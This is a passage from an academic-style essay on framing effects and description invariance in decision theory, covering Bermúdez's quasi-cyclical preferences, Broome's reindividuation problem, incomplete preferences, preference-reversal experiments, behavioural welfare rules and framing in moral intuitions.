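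Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Let o be an outcome, F₁ and F₂ two ways of framing it, and A some alternative. Reading X ≻ Y as "she prefers X to Y", a person has quasi-cyclical preferences if

F₁(o) ≻ A ≻ F₂(o)

and she knows that F₁ and F₂ frame the same outcome. Bermúdez agrees that there are good reasons to call ordinary circular preferences irrational, since whatever the person picks, there is something she would rather have. Quasi-cyclical preferences don't form a circle, provided that F₁(o) and F₂(o) count as separate items. Without the frames, the formula becomes o ≻ A ≻ o, which means that Agamemnon prefers killing Iphigenia to refusing and also prefers refusing to killing her.

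Bermúdez replies that nobody can remove the frames. In his view, people always think of an option in some particular way, so they prefer outcomes as framed in that way and never choose among bare outcomes. He therefore rejects extensionality, Arrow's name for description invariance.

Bermúdez argues that quasi-cyclical preferences can be rational. He starts from a limit of standard decision theory, which takes preferences as given and requires only that they be consistent. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, thought it applied only to "small worlds", where a person already knows every available action and outcome and how she ranks them. In most real decisions, she first has to work out what her options are and what counts for and against each. The reasons she notices depend on how she frames the problem, so she ought to try several frames if the problem is complicated. Bermúdez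 concludes that any quasi-cyclical preferences she ends up with are rational because the process that produced them was rational.

That last step is doubtful, because a careful process can still leave a person with conflicts to resolve. A detective who interviews every witness has acted sensibly, but she can't sensibly believe them all if they contradict one another.

### Which framing effects he exempts

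Bermúdez defends only those framing effects in which the person knows that the descriptions match, the problem is too complex to fall under a single value, and a response with several sides to it is appropriate. In the disease problem and the ground beef experiments, he says, people usually don't realise that the two versions are equivalent, and they typically back down when someone points this out.

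There is less evidence than this suggests that people revise their answers when they see both descriptions. In the experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, most people who had rated the same beef differently under two labels kept their ratings after seeing both labels together. Knowing that both descriptions apply to the same thing is therefore not enough to separate the framing effects that Bermúdez defends from the ones he doesn't. The distinction has to depend more on the requirement of complexity. That requirement excludes a rating of how lean some beef is, but perhaps not the disease problem, where someone could knowingly give two answers because she cares both about rescuing people for certain and about not abandoning anyone to certain death.

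### Preferences or reasons

Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, distinguishes two claims in Bermúdez's work: that people have quasi-cyclical preferences, and that such preferences can be rational. Several of the 2022 commentators dispute the first claim. According to the philosopher Francesco Guala, Bermúdez mistakes pro tanto reasons for preferences. A pro tanto reason counts in favour of an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. Agamemnon has one reason to obey Artemis and another to spare his daughter. His preference, in the decision-theoretic sense, is what he arrives at after weighing them.

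Lau similarly argues in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* that someone who says she prefers coffee to tea means that she does if all else is equal. She isn't inconsistent if she orders tea in a café whose coffee is watery and overpriced. In the same way, Agamemnon would rather fail his people than murder his daughter if all else were equal. He can have this general preference and still decide, taking everything into account, to kill her. On Lau's reading, what he calls the killing makes no difference to that decision.

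Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, put the objection in economic terms. They argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. A tenant may prefer a short commute to a long one and a low rent to a high one, but have to choose between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby. Her preferences are not cyclical. She has to make a trade-off, and a description that stresses the commute may affect how she makes it. Weisel and Zultan allow that framing can also change how people perceive an aspect of an outcome, in which case its effect can't be neatly divided into separate trade-offs.

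Another reply is to accept the preferences but deny that frames make them rational. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, observes that the people in Bermúdez's examples know that both frames describe the same outcome, neutrally understood. If Agamemnon can think of the outcome neutrally, he can also rank it neutrally, so there is no reason to define his preferences only over framed versions of it.

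Bermúdez replies that there is no neutral view, because any way of thinking about an outcome is itself a frame. But he introduces the example by saying that Agamemnon has a single option, bringing about Iphigenia's death, and frames it in two ways. If that description is a third frame, Agamemnon can use it to compare killing her with refusing. He needs this comparison because he can't carry out the act under one description and avoid it under the other. If he still can't rank the two, his reasons conflict and he has no settled preference, which isn't the same as having two opposed preferences.

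### Frames as tools

Bermúdez also argues that changing the frame can help people act well. A woman might plan to exercise before work. When the alarm rings, she prefers another hour in bed to the benefits of the exercise, but she also prefers "having resisted temptation" to the hour in bed. Getting up would both bring the benefits and count as resisting temptation, so her preferences have the same form as Agamemnon's. If she thinks of getting up as resisting temptation, she can do what she most prefers at that moment and doesn't need willpower to act against her preferences.

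Experiments with children support the claim that reframing works. In a 1975 study by Mischel and Baker, a child could ring a bell for a small treat at once or wait for a larger one. Children prompted to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" and pretzels as "little, brown logs" waited 13 minutes on average. Those prompted to think of them as chewy or crunchy waited five. This shows that how a child thinks of a treat affects her patience, but not that it is rational to value the treat differently.

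Lau explains the woman's case without quasi-cyclical preferences. If having resisted temptation is valuable, getting up always had that value, and she left it out when she preferred to stay in bed. The new frame corrects that omission. Lau also doubts that thoughts of virtue are usually strong enough to get anyone out of bed.

The same disagreement arises over fairness. Two people are stuck in a car in a snowdrift, and each can stay inside or get out and dig. When each thinks only of herself, she most wants to stay warm while the other digs, and ranks digging together second. But if she thinks about what "we" should do and cares about fairness, she ranks digging together first. Bermúdez holds that she can reason her way from the first way of framing the choice to the second. She may notice that she dislikes digging alone partly because it is unfair, and that staying inside while the other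 digs is unfair in the same way.

Bermúdez treats the resulting preferences as quasi-cyclical: the person prefers digging together, seen as "ours", to staying inside, and prefers staying inside to digging together, seen as "mine". Lau thinks she simply gave fairness too little weight at first and then corrected herself. That seems the better description of someone who drops the earlier ranking. Bermúdez's case depends on people who continue to hold both rankings at once, and the argument from fairness gives them a reason to abandon one.

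### When every description is a different option

Treating framed outcomes as the objects of choice also creates a problem for description invariance. If a packet of beef labelled "85% lean" is a different option from the same packet labelled "15% fat", then two different descriptions never denote the same option. The principle has nothing to apply to, and people satisfy it whatever they choose.

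*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern 2018) presents a formal theory in which options are pieces of text resembling short computer programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM; otherwise buy Google". One example is the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The theory treats "90 of 100 patients live through surgery" and "10 of 100 patients die" as separate statements, and a person need not treat them as equivalent. Someone who finds surgery more attractive when given the first statement than when given the second therefore violates none of the axioms.

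To represent people who do see the connection, Blume and colleagues add a list of statements that a person takes to be obviously true, which might include the statement that k patients out of 100 live exactly when 100 − k die. With that statement on her list, the two versions are the same choice for her, and she can no longer rank surgery differently in each. The list keeps the principle from being empty and, like the reflection test of 1986, makes equivalence depend on the person. But the conclusions about who is at fault are almost the opposite of Bermúdez's. Patients who never connect the two statements are excused, while Agamemnon, who knows that his two descriptions match, would be at fault.

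The philosopher John Broome raised the same problem about transitivity. In his example, a man called Maurice has preferences that seem to form a cycle. He prefers visiting Rome to going mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay when he could be climbing.

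Maurice can protest that staying at home is two different things. Write Hᵣ for staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, and Hₘ for staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. With R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences become

Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ

and the cycle has gone. The trouble is that anyone can do this with any cycle. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, calls the strategy "reindividuation" and examines attempts to use it to rescue decision theory from counterexamples. As Filipović notes, Broome's warning is that it can leave the rules of rationality with no content.

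### Broome's remedy

Broome's solution is to let a person count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence then depends on whether turning down the mountains really is cowardly and whether that cowardice is worth caring about. If both are true, Hᵣ and Hₘ are different outcomes and he is consistent. Otherwise, they are the same outcome and his preferences are circular.

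Suppose a shopper plans to throw away the label on a packet of beef and make a stew. The label doesn't affect the stew, and she knows that "85% lean" and "15% fat" mean the same thing. It isn't rational for her to prefer the stew under one label to the same stew under the other, so there is only one outcome. If she buys the packet when it is labeled "85% lean" but refuses it when it is labeled "15% fat", she violates description invariance.

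The answer changes if she is cooking for a guest who will see the packet and worries about fat. The label then affects how the evening goes, so the two packets lead to different outcomes, and she can rationally prefer the first without violating description invariance. She has to point to a difference that it makes sense to care about, and saying that the packets feel different to her isn't enough.

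Lau gives a less obvious case that also passes the test. People who believe that intelligence can grow may do better at a difficult project than people who believe it is fixed. If so, a person's prospects depend on which belief she holds when she takes on the project, and she can rationally prefer taking it on with one belief to taking it on with the other. Lau concludes that the person is choosing the project together with a way of thinking about it, so the choice can depend on the frame without violating extensionality.

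Agamemnon's case is harder to settle by this method. The same girl dies and the same wind returns whether he calls the killing obedience or murder, so he seems to have no reason to prefer one to the other, and the two descriptions pick out one outcome. Bermúdez can answer that reasons depend on frames, which would make it rational to value the killing differently under each. Broome's test presupposes a view about which preferences are rational, and he and his critics disagree about that.

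Broome knew that his remedy had this drawback. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he directed the argument at a view descended from David Hume, that reason can require people to be consistent but gives no grounds for criticising what they want. If consistency means nothing until someone has decided which preferences are rational, then consistency can't be the only requirement. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the Humean view by arguing that decision theory assumes that the statement of a problem already includes everything relevant to the person, so the theory doesn't cover whether she has stated it properly. This may save the Humean view, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use description invariance as a test, since the dispute is about whether the wording is relevant.

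### Conflicts that leave a gap

A person with conflicting reasons can also have neither quasi-cyclical preferences nor a settled ranking. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, accept Bermúdez's conclusion that some framing effects are rational, but they derive it from incomplete preferences. They distinguish a descriptive frame, which is the wording someone gives the chooser, from a conceptual frame, which is the chooser's own idea of the options, values and reasons involved. Description invariance concerns only descriptive frames, whereas Agamemnon supplies both of his frames himself.

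Sher and McKenzie then distinguish two sources of incompleteness. One is imprecision, as with the person who had only a rough idea of what a hat was worth to her. They regard a framing effect of this kind as neither good nor bad, provided she never picks an option that is definitely worse by her own values. They limit this view to single choices, since a series raises further questions, such as whether individually permissible steps can add up to a loss, as in a money pump.

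The other source is conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man in wartime who was torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. He ranks staying first as a son but leaving first as a citizen. He accepts both standards but has no higher principle for deciding between them when they conflict. Considering only one would give him a clear answer, but it would not settle what he should do given both. He has to look at the decision from both sides to understand it, so Sher and McKenzie agree with Bermúdez that rationality can require sensitivity to frames.

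Agamemnon ranks the sacrifice above refusal as a commander and below it as a father. These rankings belong to different standards, so they don't contradict each other, and he may have no overall ranking. *Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects* (2022) also argues that attributing quasi-cyclical preferences to him misrepresents him. It suggests different accounts depending on whether a preference ordering is supposed to record which acts he thinks better or what he is disposed to do. The distinction matters because someone can be disposed to do one thing and still have no view about which is better.

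Incompleteness explains why either choice might be permissible, but it doesn't help Sartre's young man decide. Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that the leading formal models don't cover this problem, because those models assume that a person has already combined her values into one ranking.

### Choosing before the conflict is resolved

The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory for people who have to act before they have resolved such a conflict. In it, a person may regard several ways of ranking her options as permissible, including compromises between them. An option is admissible if it is best on at least one permissible ranking. If more than one option is admissible, she can use a secondary consideration to pick among them, such as how badly each could turn out. Picking an option this way doesn't commit her to thinking it is better than the others.

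On this account, a person who makes a preference reversal may be answering under an unresolved conflict. Consider a P-bet with a 70% chance of ¥24 and a $-bet with a 25% chance of ¥80. Suppose that a woman can't decide whether to be cautious, treating the value of money as its square root, or to go by the average payoff. Each standard gives a cash equivalent for each bet:

| | If she is cautious | If she goes by the average |
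|---|---|---|
| P-bet | ¥11.76 | ¥16.80 |
| $-bet | ¥5.00 | ¥20.00 |

The P-bet is better by the first standard and the $-bet by the second, so both are admissible. Either could leave her with nothing, and she might take the P-bet because it is less likely to. When someone asks her to price the bets, any sum from ¥5 to ¥20 is defensible for the $-bet and any sum from ¥11.76 to ¥16.80 for the P-bet. If she prices the $-bet at ¥18 and the P-bet at ¥15, she has chosen the P-bet but priced the $-bet higher. She hasn't changed her values or made a mistake about them, because her values don't determine which bet is better.

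She settles the conflict differently in each answer, however. If she always favoured the option less likely to leave her with nothing, she would take any sum above ¥5 instead of the $-bet and any sum above ¥11.76 instead of the P-bet. Those prices agree with her choice of the P-bet. Levi's theory therefore permits preference reversals without predicting them. To explain why they are so common, it needs a further psychological claim, that asking people for a price makes them settle the conflict differently. Loomes and Pogrebna's results are consistent with this claim, since reversals almost disappeared when they inferred values from choices between bets and cash.

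### Paying to choose

It is hard to tell from a person's choices whether she has no preference or a weak one, because she has to pick something either way. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, addressed this by charging people to choose. Their participants, 175 students at a Chinese university, chose nine times between the two bets described above, with other questions in between. They also valued each bet through a series of choices between it and sure sums.

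In another part of the experiment, a student comparing a bet with a sure sum could pay ¥0.10 to choose between them or let a computer pick one at random for free. Suppose the bet is worth ¥15 to her and the sure sum is ¥17. The random draw is worth about ¥16, while paying to take the sure sum leaves her with ¥16.90, so she should pay. The draw is the better deal only if the two values differ by less than about ¥0.20, so a student with a precise value for the bet should hardly ever choose the draw. The students also made similar comparisons in which a chance of winning ¥100 replaced the sure sum.

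Of the 175 students, 77.7% took the random draw at least once, and 64.6% took it two or more times in the same task. Taking it repeatedly is better evidence of incomplete preferences, because a student with a precise value could be indifferent at one of the sums on offer but not at several. The range of sums over which students left the decision to the computer averaged ¥1.35 for the P-bet and ¥4.74 for the $-bet, or about 8% and 24% of the bets' expected values. Students who had reported being less sure of their answers also tended to have wider ranges. These students seem to have known that they had no clear preference, and they were surer about the P-bet than about the $-bet, as the defence of reversals based on incomplete preferences requires.

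The students also made the usual reversals. In their first direct choice, 42.9% took the P-bet although they valued the $-bet at least as highly, and only 4.6% did the opposite. If incomplete preferences caused these reversals, they should be more common among students whose ranges for the two bets overlapped, because those students couldn't rank the bets. Half of these 56 students made the usual reversal, compared with 39.5% of the other 119, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of those 119, 60 switched between the bets over the nine direct choices, although their ranges implied a clear ranking.

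Shi and colleagues then simulated the experiment a million times, assuming that the same incomplete preferences produced both the choices and the valuations. Depending on the details, between 9.8% and 25.1% of the simulated students reversed in one direction or the other, compared with 47.5% of the real ones. The usual reversal was at most 1.67 times as common as the opposite one in the simulations, but more than nine times as common among the real students. A model in which people randomise deliberately to hedge against uncertainty about their own tastes did little better. The simulations matched the real results much more closely when the researchers estimated the randomness in choices separately from that in valuations, which means giving up procedure invariance.

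Incompleteness does not excuse many of the values that students stated for the $-bet. Of the 84 students who had a range for that bet, 36 valued it above the top of their range and only eight below the bottom. Some of these gaps may be small, because the method located each value only to within about a yuan. But a student was willing to pay ¥0.10 to take any sum above her range instead of the bet, so valuing the bet above that range contradicted a preference she did have.

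## Which answer counts when answers conflict

The invariance principles can show that two answers are inconsistent, but not which one to discard. In an experiment published in 1990, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, remark that being given a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't settle whether the sellers' valuation is too high or the choosers' is too low.

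Officials sometimes have to act on one of two conflicting answers. Slovic describes a problem about two road safety programmes, one of which would save more lives but at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the programmes, 67% favoured the one that would save more lives. When other people did a matching task with the same programmes, only 4% of their answers implied that preference. A transport department that wanted to follow public opinion would fund the programme that saves more lives if it held a vote, and the other if it relied on the matching task.

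### Preferences made on the spot

A person who gives conflicting answers may have had no preference before she was asked. Slovic borrows a comparison from Tversky and Thaler to describe the possibilities. Her values might be like her body temperature, which exists before anyone measures it, though a thermometer can misread it. She might know them directly, as she knows the multiplication table. Or they might be like baseball pitches to the umpire who says "they ain't nothing till I call them", and not exist until someone asks about them.

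Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the umpire's view. When options are complex, important or unfamiliar, a person has no existing preference to report, so she constructs one while answering. She might start from a prominent number and adjust it, ignore whatever the options have in common, or bring in a new consideration that makes one option clearly best. A different question can change the steps she takes and therefore the preference she forms.

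This changes how to interpret the earlier finding that people overprice the $-bet. Slovic points out that "overpriced" means only that a person's price for the bet is higher than the sum she would accept instead of the bet in a straight choice. It doesn't imply that the choice shows her true preference and the price distorts it. A pan balance and a spring scale both measure an object's definite weight, but if preferences are constructed, a person may have no definite value for the bet that pricing and choice could both measure.

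But reversals alone don't establish the umpire's view. If they come from predictable errors, as Shubatt and Yang think, a person can still have a true preference, and the less error-prone task is the better guide to it. The two accounts can predict the same answers but differ on whether one of those answers is correct.

If Slovic is right, whoever asks the question is partly responsible for the answer. Economists often value environmental improvements by asking people what they would pay for them. In a 1993 experiment by Irwin and others, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them did both. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that the designers of such surveys should work as architects rather than archaeologists, helping people build a value they can defend by taking them through each consideration and how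 much it matters. The philosopher Douglas MacLean concluded that a doctor who explains the options when seeking a patient's consent is helping to form the preference she is supposed to respect, and that she has to do it without dominating the patient.

### Ranking options only where the answers agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that doesn't require anyone to find a true preference. They describe a choice situation by its menu, the options on offer, and its frame. In their sense, a frame is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an adviser would not count when judging the options. Let C(M, f) be the options that a person is willing to choose from menu M in frame f. The rule is:

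x ranks above y if y is not in C(M, f) for any frame f and any menu M that contains both x and y.

In other words, x is better for her than y only if she never chooses y when she could have x.

Suppose a woman chooses a P-bet over a $-bet but prices the $-bet higher. Under the payment rule that Tversky and colleagues used, a participant could end up playing whichever bet she had priced higher, so pricing amounts to choosing between the same two bets in a second frame. Her direct choice prevents the $-bet from ranking above the P-bet, and her prices prevent the reverse, so neither bet ranks above the other.

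The rule can still compare each bet with some sums of money. In the worked example of contingent weighting, a person's choices implied values of $7.30 for the P-bet and $4.48 for the $-bet, while her stated prices were $8.11 and $12.61. Under the rule, the $-bet is better for her than any sum below $4.48, worse than any sum above $12.61, and unranked against the sums in between. The P-bet is unranked only against sums between $7.30 and $8.11.

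This second calculation treats pricing as a series of choices between a bet and cash. If an analyst describes every pricing task that way, the woman has never picked the $-bet from a menu that included the P-bet, and the rule ranks the P-bet higher. Whether her answers give a ranking therefore depends on how the analyst describes the task.

Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that analysts may also disagree about what belongs to the option and what belongs to the frame. They suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. When a person decides is a fact about her choosing, so it belongs to the frame. If analysts put every feature into the option, as Broome's Maurice did, past choices would give them no guidance.

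A ranking produced by this rule can't be circular, even if the person's choices are. Suppose the rule ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. From a menu of all three, she couldn't choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available. But she has to choose something, so the rule can't have produced that ranking. The person in the regret theory example chose the P-bet over the $-bet, the $-bet over $7, and $7 over the P-bet. If she picks the P-bet when all three are available, the rule ranks the P-bet above the $-bet and the $-bet above the $7. It leaves the P-bet and the $7 unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available.

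Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, whatever a person picks from a menu, in any frame, counts as one of the best options on that menu for her. They prove that every other ranking with this property makes fewer distinctions than theirs. But a single contrary answer stops the rule from ranking one option above another. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants often gave different answers when the same question was repeated, and the rule, taken literally, would give a careless answer the same weight as a considered one. The rule also makes fewer comparisons as researchers discover more frames that affect people's choices.

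Bernheim and Rangel would recover some rankings by setting aside choices that a person made while misunderstanding the options. In their example, someone chooses x when he hears the options described but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark for him to read, the choice of x is the better guide to his preferences. Lichtenstein's student may be a similar case, since he seems to have overlooked a possible loss when he priced one of his bets. If so, an analyst could discard that price and keep his repeated choice of the other bet. This approach does not resolve the cancer problem, because someone who reads that 10 of 100 patients die during surgery has not misread anything.

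Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking people which of their answers should stand only adds one more choice, made in its own frame, and that an analyst needs a reason to give that choice priority. They also doubt that the more common answer should take priority. Researchers can invent any number of variations on a frame, so counting the frames that produce an answer means little, and people may understand their options best in a frame they rarely encounter.

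### Working with the people who don't switch

Bernheim and Rangel's rule needs each person's choices in every frame, but researchers often see each person in only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what can be learned from such data when there are two options and two frames. They make four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change which option a person prefers.
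- The frame a person sees is unrelated to how she would choose, as when researchers assign it at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
- The frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction.

In the lung cancer experiment, for example, 18% of the people who read survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read mortality figures. By the last assumption, anyone who chose radiation despite the survival wording would also have chosen it under the mortality wording, so 18% of people would choose radiation either way. The 56% who chose surgery despite the mortality wording would also have chosen it under the survival wording. The remaining 26% would choose surgery under the survival wording and radiation under the mortality wording.

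| | Radiation under mortality wording | Surgery under mortality wording |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation under survival wording | 18% | 0% |
| Surgery under survival wording | 26% | 56% |

So 74% of people would answer consistently, and 0.18/0.74, or about 24%, of them prefer radiation. In general, if an option attracts a share L of people in the frame that discourages it and H in the frame that encourages it, the share of consistent people who prefer it is

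L / (L + 1 − H).

In the original disease problem, 22% of students took the sure option under one wording and 72% under the other. The same formula implies that only half of the students would have answered consistently, and that 44% of those preferred the sure option.

Each assumption can fail. The first fails if the wording changes what patients prefer, as it may when they take mortality figures as a warning from the doctor. The third fails when people make the same mistake under both wordings. For example, someone who confuses the two treatments, and so chooses surgery both times, is wrongly counted as preferring surgery.

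The method also makes the strong assumption that nobody switches against the direction of the frame, but it still gives a bound if some people do. Suppose 5% of people would choose radiation only under the survival wording. Then 13% would always choose radiation and 51% would always choose surgery, so the share of consistent people who prefer radiation falls to 13/64, or about 20%. Goldin and Reck prove that people who switch the unexpected way always move the estimate towards one half, so the true figure is at most 24%. Researchers can check the assumption by having the same people answer both ways. In Loomes and Pogrebna's main experiment, almost all the reversals went the usual way.

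None of this shows what the 26% who switch would prefer. If all of them prefer surgery, 18% of the whole group prefers radiation, and if all of them prefer radiation, the figure is 44%. That range is wide, but surgery has a majority throughout it. In the disease problem, the range for the sure option is 22% to 72%, so either option could have the majority. If people can switch in both directions, the range for radiation widens to between zero and 62%, so most people could prefer radiation even though most chose surgery under each wording.

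To apply the 24% figure to everyone, a researcher has to assume that people who switch have the same preferences, on average, as people who don't. That assumption will often be false. People who care a great deal about avoiding death during treatment may choose radiation however the doctor describes the options, while people who see little difference between the treatments choose according to the wording. Goldin and Reck found a similar relation in company pension data, where employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol.

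They suggest two remedies. A researcher can compare people who are alike in age, education and other recorded characteristics, and assume that within each group those who switch want the same things as those who don't. Alternatively, she can change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want, for instance by making some of them memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. She can then use choices made without this extra strain to estimate the preferences of the people it makes inconsistent. Extending the result to everyone else who switches requires a further assumption.

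### The rational agent inside

To calculate a figure for the whole population, Goldin and Reck assume that everyone has a definite preference between the treatments, including people whose choice depends on the wording. They note that a reader who doubts this assumption can use only the figure for people who choose consistently.

Infante and colleagues think economists have no general reason to expect such hidden preferences to exist. They use the term "preference purification" for attempts to work out what a person would have chosen if she hadn't made mistakes. In their view, this treats people as if each had an inner rational agent, with coherent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions, even if nobody literally believes in such an agent. They object that purification works only if coherent preferences remain once the mistakes are removed, and that its advocates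 haven't shown that they do.

In one thought experiment, Joe takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but also perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these considerations don't settle which is better, he can follow his inclination towards whichever is in front without any mistake in reasoning. His choices then depend on the display just as Joe's do, so removing Joe's mistakes would not reveal a preference that is independent of the display.

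Savage's correction of his own preferences shows how hard it is to say which of two conflicting answers is the mistake. He had preferred a sure $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He had also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violate the independence axiom. Savage rewrote both problems as a draw from 100 numbered tickets and saw that only eleven tickets affected either choice. The question in both was whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he reversed the second preference. Infante and colleagues accept this as a reasonable way for him to decide, but they see no reason to think that his feeling about this reduced problem was more correct than his feelings about the original two.

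This objection has less force against Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which uses only what people choose. The paper *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents the rule as advantageous because it needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. Infante and colleagues find the basic rule unhelpful because it leaves so much unranked, and they say the purification happens later, when the analyst discards suspect choices. Whether that step needs an inner agent depends on why the analyst discards the choices. She can establish that someone couldn't read a label in the dark even if she doesn't know what he would ideally want, but she needs much more to call a choice mistaken merely because the display influenced it.

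The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticised, replied that we can infer Joe's preferences from ordinary facts about him, without imagining an agent inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can conclude that he prefers fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer that Joe's regrets may also depend on the setting. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but he might have regretted having to eat the fruit if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria. Asking which of these moments expresses his true self doesn't help if his idea of his true self also varies.

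Hausman also proposed testing people in conditions that don't bias them. Infante and colleagues use preference reversals to question whether this is possible. Choosing between two bets and valuing each one separately both seem unbiased, but people rank the bets differently under the two methods. An experimenter who calls one method neutral has therefore already decided which ranking counts as the person's preference.

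*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purification means making her preferences coherent, it doesn't need the dubious assumption that she has a flawless reasoner inside her. But coherence still doesn't determine which answer counts, because a person can usually make two conflicting answers coherent by changing either one.

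Infante and colleagues themselves allow a modest form of correction. Suppose a doctor has to treat an unconscious patient who earlier gave inconsistent answers to a survey about treatments. The doctor can adjust the answers to fit expected utility theory and use them to decide. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation, and they don't object to it as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

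### Opportunity instead of preference

Thoma (2020) observes that judging people's welfare by their own preferences is appealing partly because it shows humility about what is good for others. Sugden tries to keep that humility without assuming that people's preferences are coherent. His *Opportunity and Preference Learning* describes the failures of standard choice theory as systemic and not just the result of mistakes, but argues that they don't require abandoning the case for markets.

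He set out his alternative in *The opportunity criterion* in 2004. It judges an economic system by the opportunities it gives people, on the grounds that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. An arrangement that lets the woman have either the P-bet or the $-bet is better for her than one that offers only the P-bet. Nobody has to decide whether her choice or her price shows what she wants, because she can take whichever bet she wants when the time comes. In the paper's model, rational traders compete to profit from consumers who are not rational, and the resulting market still satisfies the criterion.

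Joe might endorse this standard even if he knows the display affects him. Infante and colleagues suggest that a citizen can see public officials as her agents and want them to respect her choices, including those that depend on context. Welfare economists usually address a benevolent planner, who wants to know what would make Joe better off and so has to pick between his answers.

*Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's approach a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it makes too little use of what psychologists know about people. The paper draws on self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation. Sugden's approach is also limited in practice, because adding an option to a menu increases opportunity, but an official often has to replace one option with another. The old and new menus then each have an option the other lacks. The transport department can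 pay for only one road safety programme, and the doctor can give her unconscious patient only one treatment. Neither can leave the decision to the people it affects, so both still need a way to weigh conflicting answers.

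## Whether a failure of invariance shows that a verdict was exploited

A patient agrees to an operation after her surgeon tells her that 90% of patients survive it. Later she realises that she would have refused if he had said that 10% die, and she accuses him of exploiting her. A verdict is exploited, in the sense meant here, if a presentation obtained it that someone or something selected for its effect on the judge and not for its bearing on the merits. The patient's accusation rests on an inference:

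1. Her verdict changes between two equivalent presentations.
2. So something other than the merits moved it.
3. So whoever chose the presentation exploited her.

The inference from 1 to 2 needs three premises. First, the presentations convey the same relevant information, since otherwise the difference between them may bear on the merits. Second, the change in presentation caused the change in answer, rather than the wavering that makes people answer the same question differently on different days. Third, the merits favour one answer. If the patient's values do not rank the operation against the alternative, the wording may only have settled what her values left open.

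The step from 2 to 3 requires the premise that the surgeon chose the wording for its effect on her answer. Irrelevant things often influence judgments without anyone exploiting anybody. For example, a tired teacher may mark the last essay in a pile too harshly, though nobody has taken advantage of her.

### The dispute over moral intuitions

Philosophers have examined the move from 1 to 2 most closely in ethics. Moral intuitionists hold that some moral judgments are justified without any supporting argument. In 2008 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to argue against this view. Demaree-Cotton (2014) sets out his reasoning in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*. He argues that intuitions need independent support if people form them in circumstances that make them unreliable and ought to know this. Framing effects occur in many circumstances and make intuitions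 unreliable, and we ought to know this. Intuitions formed in those circumstances therefore need independent support.

One framing effect concerns a runaway trolley that will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. More people approve of diverting it when the wording mentions saving the five than when it mentions killing the one, although everyone knows that diverting it does both. Demaree-Cotton agrees that the wording has no more bearing on whether the act is right than the storyteller's accent does.

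Demaree-Cotton objects that a framing effect can be real but too small to make a judgment unreliable. To estimate the size, she compared the share of people who gave a particular answer under each version in published experiments. In one experiment, from 1996, people read two cases in which a man called Nick lies to a buyer about a fault in his car. The buyer is a stranger in one case and a friend in the other. Lying to the friend was rated as worse by 88% of those who read the stranger case first and 66% of those who read the friend case first. She concludes that the order determined 22% of the answers, and that the other 78% would have been the same either way.

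Across the statistically significant effects in Demaree-Cotton's survey, an average of 80% of answers would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that a belief is unjustified if its chance of being wrong is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think that 80% is good enough for a judgment to be justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it, though she admits her intuition about the threshold is weak.

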